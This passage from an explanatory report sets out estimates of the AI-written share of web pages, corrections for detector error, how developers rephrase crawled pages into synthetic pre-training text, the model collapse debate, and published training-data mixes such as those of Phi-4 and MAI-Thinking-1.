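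Detectors are also least reliable on mixed text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on university application essays. The detectors rarely flagged a human essay as "AI", but the error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts.

### Correcting for detector mistakes

A detector can make two kinds of mistakes. Its false-positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the share of AI-written pages that it catches. The pages it flags are a mixture of the two:

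observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving this for the true share gives the standard correction:

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In Pew's samples of .com pages, Open Pangram flagged 9.35% in 2026 and 1.09% in early 2021. Almost nobody was publishing chatbot text in 2021, so 1.09% is a reasonable estimate of the false-positive rate. If the detector catches every AI-written page, the true share for 2026 is (9.35 − 1.09) ÷ (100 − 1.09), or about 8.4%, and around one in nine of the flagged pages is human-written.

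If the detector misses some AI text, the estimate rises:

| Sensitivity | True share of .com pages |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 8.4% |
| 90% | 9.3% |
| 72% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 36% | 23.7% |

Two of these rows use measured values. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that Open Pangram caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text in a standard set of test passages, and 36% of AI-generated text in other languages. They set the detector's threshold differently from Pew, so neither rate applies exactly to Pew's pages. Still, at rates like these, correcting for missed text can matter much more than correcting for false alarms.

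The correction assumes that the pages flagged in old crawls are mistakes. Visokay and colleagues checked this by running 20,100 pages from before 2022 through Pangram 4, a newer commercial detector. Open Pangram had flagged 1,593 of them. Pangram 4 flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593, so the old flags were almost certainly errors. It is harder to check whether the false-positive rate has stayed the same since then. If people have picked up chatbots' phrasing, detectors may now flag more human writing than they did in 2021.

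Correcting for detector errors hardly changes Graphite's estimate of the share of articles written by AI in early 2026, lowering the average across its three detectors from 49.9% to about 49.6%. The detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written, and on average they missed between 0.1% and 2% of test articles written by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But the test articles had no human editing, which makes them easier to detect than much of what people publish.

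Dolezal and colleagues reported that Pangram's detector made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, but they used only 20 AI-written and 20 human texts for each length. A detector with no errors on 20 texts could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%.

Detectors can also miss more AI text as models improve. He and Govindan used Binoculars, a free detector that measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models. In tests with sites built in 2025, their method missed only about 2% of AI-dominated sites. In September 2026, after the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder, they made 67 new sites with it, and the method detected none of them. It also missed every test site they generated with GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 660 of the new Wix blog posts they gave it, but they estimated that using it on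 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000.

He and Govindan therefore present their 20.9% as a lower bound. They suspect the detector missed text from newer models, so the dip from 25.0% probably doesn't mean people have stopped building AI-written sites. The most recent period also has only 2,839 sites.

A weakness of this research is its reliance on one company, Pangram. The Pew, Dolezal, Russell and Visokay teams all used its detectors, and Graphite included one in its average. Pangram gave research credits to two of the teams, and some of its employees co-wrote the newspaper study. Outside tests of its commercial detector have mostly been favourable, but if its detectors share a flaw, these studies could all be wrong in the same direction.

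### A higher estimate for all pages

Visokay and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to correct for detector error. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They scored every page with Open Pangram and also scored pages containing English with Binoculars. They used a statistical model to estimate the detectors' error rates and the AI-written share together, allowing false-positive rates to vary by language, text length and type of site. They estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%.

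For English-only pages the figure was 32.8%, more than three times what Pew found a month earlier with the same free detector. Much of the difference comes from which pages each study counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with less than 500 characters of main text, not counting menus and other boilerplate, which left 58% of the archived pages. At that rate, if every page Pew flagged had passed the filter, Pew's 10% would become about 17% of the remaining pages.

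Correcting for AI text that the detector missed, assuming a sensitivity of 72%, raises the figure again, from 17% to about 22%. The comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues is 33% for English-only pages, or 28% if pages that combine English with another language are included. The remaining gap may exist because they seem to have used a more sensitive detector threshold. In crawls from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages in their study but about 1% of pages in Pew's.

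Some evidence suggests that the lower figures are closer to the truth. Pew ran 62,370 pages through Pangram 3.3, then the company's main commercial detector, and got an overall share close to Open Pangram's. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but that rate is high partly because most pages are human-written and easy to classify. After allowing for chance, Pew reported an agreement score of 0.61. If the two detectors flagged equal numbers of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5% of pages and that each also flagged only about 63% of the pages the other did.

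Open Pangram seems to make many mistakes on individual pages, but its false alarms and misses roughly cancel out in Pew's totals. If Pangram 3.3 is nearly always right, Pew's 10% needs little correction, and the AI share among English pages with a reasonable amount of text is closer to 17% than 33%. If Pangram 3.3 also misses a lot of AI text, 33% becomes more plausible.

Binoculars does little to settle this. The formula divides by the difference between a detector's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, and Visokay and colleagues' model estimated that difference at close to zero for Binoculars on ordinary web pages. By that estimate, Binoculars flagged AI-written pages about as often as human ones. Their overall estimate therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram, and its narrow interval doesn't capture every way Open Pangram's error rates could be off.

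Even by the highest of these estimates, people wrote most of the crawled pages. The best evidence for the claim that the web is now mostly machine-written is Graphite's figure, which covers only new articles and puts the machine-written share at almost exactly half.

The studies also seem to disagree about whether AI writing is still spreading. Graphite found a plateau from early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that the AI-written share of all pages had risen by 8.1 points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Both could be true for a while, because the AI share of all pages can keep rising after the share of new pages levels off. For example, if an archive holds 100 old human-written pages and gains 20 new pages a year, half of them AI-written, the AI share of the whole archive is 8% after one year, 14% after two and 19% after three.

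In this example, though, the rise slows each year, from eight points to six and then to less than five. A constant share of new pages can't explain an acceleration unless people are also publishing faster or replacing old pages. AI may be spreading to pages that aren't articles, such as those of small businesses, and site owners may be rewriting old text or switching to AI. He and Govindan found some evidence of switching in a study of 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. The newer pages looked markedly more machine-written on 14% of the sites, compared with about 1% when the dates were shuffled at random.

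### Commercial sites and institutions

AI writing is much more common on commercial sites than on those of universities and governments:

| Address | Pew, early 2021 | Pew, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 5.8% |

Pew's figures for .edu and .gov are barely above the 2021 false-alarm level. They also come from small samples. The detector flagged about five of Pew's 669 .gov pages from 2026, so one more would have changed the share noticeably. Visokay and colleagues sampled extra pages from well-connected sites, partly to make comparisons like this more reliable.

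Part of the gap between .com and .edu comes from detector error. In crawls from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 5.2% of English .com pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample but only 2.2% of .edu pages, which would make commercial sites look more AI-written even if nobody used AI. The gap remains after correcting for this error. It also remains after adjusting for language, page length and how well connected the sites are, which leaves .com about 19 points above both .edu and .gov.

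Money is a likely reason that some sites are AI-dominated. He and Govindan judged that 79.6% of AI-dominated sites had a clear financial incentive, such as selling a service or showing adverts, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Personal and organisational sites were rarely AI-dominated.

AI writing is also more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, a score based on the number and importance of the sites that link to them. In the top group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages had AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom group. The two lowest-ranked groups, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, accounted for about 79% of the total increase in AI text since December 2021.

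### Other languages

Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 17.0% of pages with no English, about half the rate for English-only pages. This is one of their least certain results because, by their estimate, Open Pangram's sensitivity exceeds its false-positive rate by only about 37 percentage points outside English. A true share of 17% would raise the share of pages flagged by only about 6 points, which the correction nearly triples. If the detector's sensitivity is actually twice what they assumed, the true share falls to around 8%.

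More than half of the non-English pages are in languages that don't appear in any of their test sets, and the test passages came from 2023 models. Other detectors can fail completely in a language they weren't built for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one widely downloaded detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh and rated human text as more machine-like than machine text. A survey that relied on it would report that most Kazakh writing came from AI, regardless of who wrote it.

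Machine translation also makes it harder to measure how much of the web people write. Research cited by He and Govindan shows that much of the web in less widely used languages is machine-translated. A program chose the words on a translated page, but the content may have come from a person, and detectors may not treat such pages consistently. When Russell and colleagues translated 300 English newspaper articles into 12 languages, the translations got lower AI scores on average than the originals.

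### News, Wikipedia, forums and code

Newspapers publish much less AI text than Graphite's 50% figure for articles suggests. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025, and Pangram flagged 9.1% of them for AI text. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was highest for weather reports, at 27.7%, and much lower for coverage of crime or war.

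In these newspapers, the pattern by language was the reverse of that on the web as a whole. Pangram flagged 8.0% of English articles and 31.0% of those in other languages, mostly Spanish. The non-English articles came from American outlets serving bilingual communities. Russell and colleagues think these outlets may rely more on translation and other automation, so the 31.0% figure is weak evidence about newspapers in Spain or Mexico.

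The available measurement for Wikipedia is old. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) compared articles created in August 2024 with pages collected before March 2022. Detectors set to flag only 1% of the older pages flagged more than 5% of the new English articles, with lower rates in German, French and Italian. New articles are a small part of Wikipedia, so the share across the whole encyclopedia was far lower.

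He and Govindan cite studies in which machine-written text grew sharply on Medium, a blogging site, and Quora, a question-and-answer site, but slowly on Reddit. The big web samples don't cover forums and social media well. Many social media posts are behind a login, and a typical post is shorter than the 500-character minimum in Visokay and colleagues' study. The detector also scores a page of comments as a single document, so it could miss a few chatbot replies in a long human discussion.

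These estimates don't cover program code. The detectors classify prose, and several of the studies exclude pages with too little of it. The AI-written share of public code could be much higher or lower than that of web pages.

### From a share of pages to a share of training data

AI text is more common on long pages, which supply many more training tokens than short ones. Visokay and colleagues found it on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words, 16.7% of those with 150 to 299 words and 15.2% of shorter ones. If pages in the three groups average 1,000, 220 and 100 words, the 24% of pages that contain AI text hold about 28% of all the words.

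That 28% could still overstate how much of the text AI wrote, because it includes every word on pages that a chatbot only edited. The difference between long and short pages may also be smaller than it appears, because detectors generally catch less AI text on short pages, but Visokay and colleagues assume in their model that detectors do equally well at every length.

Filters change the mix further. He and Govindan cleaned their Common Crawl pages much as a model developer would, including with a quality filter designed for training data. They removed pages without enough English prose, low-quality text and pages that mostly repeated others on the same site, which left 20.7% of the original 50.3 million pages. The length requirement removed by far the most. Applying a minimum of 150 words to Visokay and colleagues' pages would raise the AI-written share from 24% to about 26%.

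Quality filters could have a much bigger effect, in either direction. Suppose 24% of the pages contain AI text. If a filter keeps 30% of those and 15% of the human-written pages, because it favours smooth prose, 39% of the remaining pages contain AI text. If it keeps 15% of the AI pages and 30% of the human ones, the share falls to 14%. Developers may also use a detector to remove AI text deliberately.

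Developers can also use older crawls, which contain less AI text. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and 30 of the 71 snapshots that Visokay and colleagues used predate 2022. Their growth rates imply that AI text was on about 2% of pages in early 2023 and 11% in January 2025. If the snapshots were all the same size and the share rose steadily between those dates, a developer who pooled every snapshot since 2019 would get AI text on about 6% of the page copies. Removing duplicates would probably raise that figure, since a human-written page that has been online since 2015 may appear in dozens of snapshots but would then count only once.

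## How models turn web pages into new training text

After filtering a crawl, a developer can have a model rephrase the pages. By 2025 this had become the dominant way to make synthetic text for pre-training, according to *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (DatologyAI, 2025). DatologyAI has a financial interest in the method because it sells training-data curation, including its own rephrasing system, BeyondWeb.

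### Rephrasing, step by step

Developers first choose which pages to rewrite. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a Hugging Face study, mostly used web pages that a classifier had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational quality. Other teams rewrite pages they would otherwise discard. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how the developers of ELMOD, a German model, rewrote 83.9 billion tokens of text with poor educational scores. The result was 73.3 billion tokens long, probably because the rewriting cut repetition and chatter. Models trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on pages that had originally scored higher.

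The developer then sends each page to a generator model with a prompt. *KItCAT* (2026) reproduces a prompt from earlier research for paraphrasing a page at about the same length. It includes the instruction "Do not remove, alter, or add any factual information." Nine further instructions vary the style, so a single page can produce nine quite different paraphrases.

Here is an invented scrap of a web page:

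> HOME | RECIPES | SHOP. ok so red lentils dont need soaking, ppl always ask!! i just rinse them and simmer abt 20 min. salt at the END or they stay tough imo. Get 15% off our pans

A generator might turn it into this:

> Red lentils don't need soaking. Rinse them, then simmer for about 20 minutes. Many cooks add salt only at the end, because salt can keep lentils tough.

The rewrite drops the menu and the advert and keeps the cooking time. It also breaks the prompt's rule by presenting one person's opinion as the practice of "many cooks".

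Developers can check for errors like this before training. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) used a generator with about a billion parameters to turn web pages into formats such as questions and answers. A second model judged whether each output was faithful to its source. At first only 34.8% passed, and 57.0% contained wrong or unsupported answers. After Yu and Xiong used reinforcement learning to reward faithful rewriting, 96.1% passed. The same judge supplied the reward, so that figure may overstate how well the method works. An independent check of how well the outputs matched the names in the source found a smaller gap, with 76% of the trained generator's outputs scoring high, compared with 62% of the untrained generator's.

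A generator that follows the requested format more reliably can still produce worse training data. Niklaus and colleagues asked two generators of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, to turn pages into maths problems with solutions. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Qwen 3 always included both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had a complete solution. SmolLM2's text still made better training data, apparently because it was more varied. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with the word "Problem".

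The last step is to mix the rewritten text with original pages. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on about 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests. Models trained only on pages rewritten as tutorials scored 12.3, below the 13.8 for models trained on DCLM, a well-filtered collection of web text. Mixing the tutorials half and half with original pages gave 14.3. In a separate test of different proportions, every synthetic share from 10% to 90% beat web text alone. The best results, around 16.8, came from mixtures that were 60% to 80% synthetic, though all the text in them started from crawled pages.

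### Text from scratch, and distillation

A developer can also give the generator only a topic, without a web page, and ask for a textbook chapter or a story. The generator then supplies the facts from what it learned in training. For Cosmopedia, an open dataset, the Mixtral model wrote over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories from prompts based on web text. The results depend on what one model has learned, including its mistakes, and a generator that gets similar prompts tends to write similar text. Pleias's *It's All Training* (2026) attributes the weakness of Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and its imitators to this sameness. Those models relied on one template, the rewritten textbook.

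Pleias's own dataset, SYNTH, combines human-written sources with model-written text. It has almost 80 billion tokens and is based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles, with no web crawl. One model writes questions about a passage, and another uses that passage and a related one to write the reasoning and the answer. To vary the questions, Pleias randomly selects features such as the type, difficulty, language and imagined user. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model that saw only confident answers would learn to answer everything confidently.

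SYNTH's quality is in dispute. *It's All Training* reports that a model with about 600 million parameters trained on SYNTH beat identical models trained on English Wikipedia and on educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. When Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on SYNTH, it scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8 and not far above the 8.8 for low-quality web pages. The two teams used different models and tests, but Pleias also chose weak baselines. Neither dataset is a broad web crawl, and both comparison models did no better than guessing on MMLU, a standard knowledge test. The Pleias researchers acknowledge that their models do worse on tests that reward broad web knowledge. Hugging Face isn't neutral either, since it publishes a rival synthetic dataset.

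Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The student can learn the teacher's probabilities for each next token or train on text the teacher wrote. Training on text that a model wrote from scratch is therefore close to distillation, because the student learns what the teacher knows. When a model faithfully rephrases a web page, the facts come from the page, though the student may still pick up the rephrasing model's style. This difference matters because, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, a student's gains from a teacher's text quickly level off near the teacher's own ability.

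These methods overlap in practice. SYNTH's two generators were trained on a larger model's outputs, so SYNTH involves some distillation even though its facts come from Wikipedia.

DatologyAI tested how much of the benefit of training on text that a model writes from scratch comes from that model's knowledge. It trained billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them human text. When the other half was Cosmopedia, which a model wrote from scratch, the trained model scored 47.1%. When it was plain summaries of web pages, written by a much smaller model, the score was 46.7%. Repeating the human text gave 45.5%. Most of Cosmopedia's advantage seems to come from packing information into fewer words, which a model can do with a crawled page and a one-line prompt.

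### How much the rewriting helps

DatologyAI's main experiment trained models of three sizes on text that was 40% BeyondWeb. Their average scores on 14 tests were higher than those of models trained on ordinary web text: 57.4% versus 50.7% at 1 billion parameters, 60.8% versus 53.5% at 3 billion, and 63.7% versus 56.6% at 8 billion. The largest model needed 23.2 billion tokens of this mix to match the performance of a same-sized model trained on 180 billion tokens of web text.

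Some of that gain comes from better source text rather than from rewriting. The ordinary web text was RedPajama, which is very lightly filtered, while BeyondWeb rewrote a high-quality selection from DCLM. A narrower test gives a fairer estimate of the effect of rewriting. It used two models, each with a billion parameters, and the same 10 billion tokens of good web text. The model trained on that text twice scored 45.5%, while the model trained on it once, along with a rewritten version, scored 49.2%.

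Two academic teams asked how far synthetic text can replace human text that a developer doesn't have. Yu and Xiong tested a method they call SynPro by deliberately giving their models too little data. By a common rule of thumb, a model needs about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, or 8 billion tokens for 400 million parameters. They gave their models a tenth of that. SynPro rewrites the same pages in several rounds and, after each round, steers the generator towards material the model hasn't yet learned.

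Yang and colleagues at Apple and Stanford trained their own generator instead of using a ready-made one. They found pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and the code that implements it, and taught the model to write the second when given the first. They then ran it across the whole collection. Given a forum post asking about coffee shops in San Diego, it wrote an essay on espresso machines and a promotional piece comparing the city's coffee with New York's. The method, Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, produced another 75 billion tokens from 10 billion tokens of human text.

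Both teams compared three models of the same size. One trained repeatedly on the limited human text, another also trained on synthetic text made from it, and a third trained on far more human text. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Method | Parameters | Human tokens | Rereading | With synthetic text | With far more human text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SynPro | 400 million | 0.8 billion | 46.8 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
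| SynPro | 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 51.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| SynPro | 2 billion | 4 billion | 54.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Bootstrapped | 3 billion | 10 billion | 47.7 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| Bootstrapped | 3 billion | 50 billion | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.1 |

The two teams used different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a method. At 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro's synthetic text, made from 2.2 billion human tokens, did as well as 56.8 billion human tokens. Yu and Xiong estimate that, at the three sizes in the table, SynPro made the human text worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as rereading did.

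Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining recovered 42% of the gain from extra human text in the smaller run and 48% in the larger one. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a share of 58% with 6 billion parameters, or 1.32 of a possible 2.26 points. The conference version, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), rounds this to "up to 60%" of what a model would gain from 20 times more unique data. In the larger runs, the team ran short of distinct documents. The best-supplied 3-billion-parameter model had 482 billion unique tokens, about ten times the 50 billion, and trained on them twice. A smaller test suggested that training on text twice does almost no harm, so the repetition probably made little difference.

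Another reason to be careful with the SynPro and BeyondWeb results is that their generators had already trained on far more human text than the new models were allowed to see, and some of that knowledge may have leaked into the rewritten pages. DatologyAI acknowledges this problem in one of its tests. Yang and colleagues largely avoided it because their generator learned only from the limited collection, apart from a small ready-made model that matched up related documents. They recovered about half the gain rather than all of it, but their generator also made up more false information. In the smaller run, 15.1% of its documents contained checkable factual errors, compared with 1.8% of the human documents, and such errors could also explain the lower share.

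Combining related documents may be a better use of them than rephrasing each one separately. In *Beyond Rephrasing*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) had a model group related material and assemble it into textbooks, which did 1.17 points better than rewriting the same documents one at a time.

The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading commercial systems. The share that Yang and colleagues recovered grew with model size, but they tested only two sizes, too few to establish a trend.

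### One page, many tokens

*Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) describes pools of 716,800 training sequences, made by paraphrasing each source document 1, 10 or 50 times. At 50 paraphrases each, 14,336 documents were enough to fill a pool. If a developer kept each original alongside 50 paraphrases of the same length, 98% of the tokens would be synthetic.

The rewriting also takes fairly little compute. Niklaus and colleagues found little or no further benefit from using generators with more than about a billion parameters. They used one with 1.7 billion to make FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens rewritten from an existing web collection. This took about 14,700 GPU-hours, or roughly six days on 100 chips, and required no new requests to websites.

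A test by DatologyAI suggests that rephrasing can reduce the need to crawl. The company had 10 billion tokens of good web text and a plentiful supply of poor text. Adding the poor text unchanged gave a score of 45.6%. Rewriting the poor text first raised the score to 48.6%, but rewriting the good text the model was already training on did slightly better, at 49.2%, without any new pages.

Rewriting web pages can produce only a limited amount of useful training text. DatologyAI found that varied rewrites become critical as the amount of training text approaches a trillion tokens, because similar rewrites of the same pages add less and less. A faithful rewrite also can't include events that happened after the page was written, so a developer that wants its next model to know about this year's events needs this year's pages, or someone else's copy of them.

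### The model collapse argument

If models train on text that models wrote, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the best-known version of this argument in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They define model collapse as a degenerative process in which each generation's output pollutes the next one's training set. Rare content disappears first, and later the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

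Rare subjects can disappear even if every model learns its training data perfectly. Suppose one document in 1,000 is about a rare dialect, so a perfect model writes about it 0.1% of the time. If the model writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, the chance that none of them mentions the dialect is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the dialect is missing from the training data of the next model and all later ones. If the process continues indefinitely with no outside text, only one kind of document eventually remains, and a subject that starts with a share *q* of the documents disappears with probability 1 − *q*, or 99.9% for the dialect.

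Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue each passage, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34, but models trained on generated text lost 20 to 28 points of that improvement. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a passage about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

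In the same paper, performance degraded only slightly when each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles. Severe collapse thus depends on discarding the human text, which developers have little reason to do.

### Replies to the argument

The main reply is that developers accumulate data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reported that collapse no longer occurs if each generation trains on the original human text plus all the synthetic text made since. A simple calculation shows why. Imagine that a model estimates one number, such as an average, and each generation produces a new batch of data the same size as the original. Every batch adds some random error. If the new batch replaces the old data, the next model inherits that error in full. If the batch joins the old data, then by generation *n* it makes up only 1/*n* of the total, so it moves the estimate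 only 1/*n* as far. Squared error then grows by 1/*n*² instead of by 1:

| Generation | Squared error if new data replace old | Squared error if data accumulate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The last column never goes above π²/6, or about 1.645. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026) report in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* that later work claims this limit applies much more widely.

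Even with a limit on the error, the final estimate in the example is about 64% worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly states that, in language model training more generally, accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

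Researchers disagree partly about what counts as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, a model could count as collapsed even if its error levels off at 1.64 times the original. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. It also suggests long-term stability may require fresh human data in every round.

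Experiments with fresh data support this remedy, though not all of them used language models. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that diffusion models, which are often used to generate images, produced stable output when 90% of the data in each round was fresh and real. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists new real data and accumulated old data as the two main remedies in the literature. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data.

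Another response is filtering. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) proposes filters designed to keep repeated training stable. But *Screening Collapse* cites evidence that biased selection speeds up the loss of variety. For example, a filter that favours smooth, typical prose would remove the rare material that disappears first anyway.

Rephrasing offers a different protection. Each rewrite starts from a human page instead of the previous model's output, so an error in one rewrite doesn't have to pass to the next. Yu and Xiong checked whether SynPro's rewrites kept the spread of subjects in the original pages. They sorted 500 texts and their rewrites into eight clusters by meaning, and 99.2% of the rewrites stayed in the same cluster as their source, compared with 42.2% for the untrained generator. SynPro's text was still slightly more predictable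 than the human text, so some variety was lost. Yu and Xiong also found that keeping earlier rounds of rewrites helped. The method recovered 79% of the gain from extra human text when they kept those rounds, and 57% when they kept only the latest.

These protections apply to text that a developer makes on purpose. When AI text arrives in a crawl, the developer usually doesn't know which model wrote it or what it was based on. Vu and colleagues studied this case by having models train on each other's output. They reviewed developers' disclosures about the Llama, GPT and Phi models and concluded that developers usually reuse old data and add new web text, as the accumulation argument assumes.

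They then fine-tuned two copies of a model, one on science questions and the other on school maths, and put them through 15 rounds of training. In each round, the models could train on text that both had written in the previous round. The results below, for Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, give each model's prediction error before and after the 15 rounds (lower is better).

| Share of generated text | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
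| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 3.7 → 4.2 |
| Half | 2.8 → 2.9 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| All | 2.8 → 3.0 | 1.2 → 1.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

With an even mixture, each model kept nearly all its skill in its own subject and improved at the other's, since the generated text reflected some of what the other model had learned. With only generated text, the maths model got much worse at maths. These were fine-tuning runs on 12,500 examples a round, and the new data contained no fresh human writing, so a real crawl would probably do less harm than generated text alone.

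The models also became more alike. In the even mixture, the similarity of their answers to science questions rose from 0.73 to 0.88, where 1 means the same. Without any generated text, it fell slightly to 0.70. AI text in a crawl could therefore make competing companies' models more alike even if none of them collapses.

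## What developers say their models were trained on

The experiments with rewritten text used small models. Only developers know how much of the training text for their large commercial models came from other models, and few publish the full mix. The most detailed account from 2026 is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model released in June. Microsoft pre-trained the model on 30 trillion tokens and deliberately added no text written by language models.

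### Published training mixes

The table compares models whose developers published the main figures. "Synthetic" covers only text that a developer had a model write for training, so it excludes AI-generated text collected by web crawlers.

| Model | Year | Pre-training tokens | Synthetic share | Web share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-3 | 2020 | 300 billion | None | About 85%, including Wikipedia |
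| Microsoft's Phi-1 | 2023 | 7 billion | About 14% | About 86% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4 | 2024 | About 10 trillion | 40%, plus 15% rewritten web pages | 15% |
| Pleias's SYNTH models | 2025 | Almost 80 billion in the dataset | 100%, based on Wikipedia | No web crawl |
| Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | 30 trillion | None | 14.9% |

Two Microsoft teams built Phi-4 and MAI-Thinking-1, 18 months apart, and the later team chose to use no synthetic text. Microsoft AI argues that a model should learn its abilities instead of inheriting them from other models. It also has a commercial reason for the choice, because it advertises its "clean, enterprise-grade data". It describes MAI-Thinking-1 as competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a wide range of benchmarks. This is good evidence that a developer can build a strong model without synthetic pre-training text, although the team might have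 done better with some.

In 2026, other developers reported training on synthetic data. Poolside, which builds coding models, put the synthetic share of Laguna XS.2's training mix at about 13%. Arcee AI, an American startup, announced in January that the 17-trillion-token dataset for its Trinity Large model included more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, almost half. Arcee's head of pre-training said in a talk, *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026), that most of the synthetic data was rephrased text.

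NVIDIA also used synthetic text to pre-train Nemotron 3 Ultra. Singh pointed out that three categories in its recipe are labelled SFT (supervised fine-tuning), the stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. They contain questions, answers and conversations that developers normally save for post-training. Singh favours synthetic data, but he presented the choice between NVIDIA's approach and Microsoft's as unsettled.

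Phi-4 is the only large model here whose pre-training text came mostly from models, and only if its rewritten web pages count as synthetic. Synthetic text made up 40% of its training tokens, and the rewritten pages bring the total to 55%. These shares are high partly because Microsoft repeated the text during training. It listed 290 billion distinct synthetic tokens and trained on them almost 14 times, and it repeated the rewritten pages about five times. Synthetic text was only about 9% of the 3.3 trillion distinct tokens in the collection, or 18% with the rewritten pages.

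### How Microsoft collected its web text

MAI-Thinking-1's web share is small, but Microsoft crawled and parsed about 1.2 trillion pages to get it. Its own crawl shrank at each step:

| Step | Pages left |
| --- | --- |
| Crawl and extract the text | 1.2 trillion |
| Remove adult content, blocked sites, policy violations and pages that overlap with the PDF collection | 794 billion |
| Remove exact duplicates | 423 billion |
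| Remove near-duplicates | 190 billion, of which 73 billion in English |
| Keep only the better general English pages | 4.6 billion |

In the last step, models scored each page for qualities such as factual accuracy, writing and educational value. Microsoft threw out the lowest-scoring 70% of English pages, then applied further rules about word counts, punctuation and repeated phrases. It kept about one in 16 of the remaining English pages as general web text. It processed science, maths and programming pages separately, because ordinary filters tend to reject pages full of equations.

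Microsoft put about 300 billion pages from Common Crawl through the same process. Many were copies of pages from the same address, and keeping only the latest copy from each address left about 100 billion. In the end, Common Crawl supplied 2.8 billion general English pages, or 38% of the combined total.

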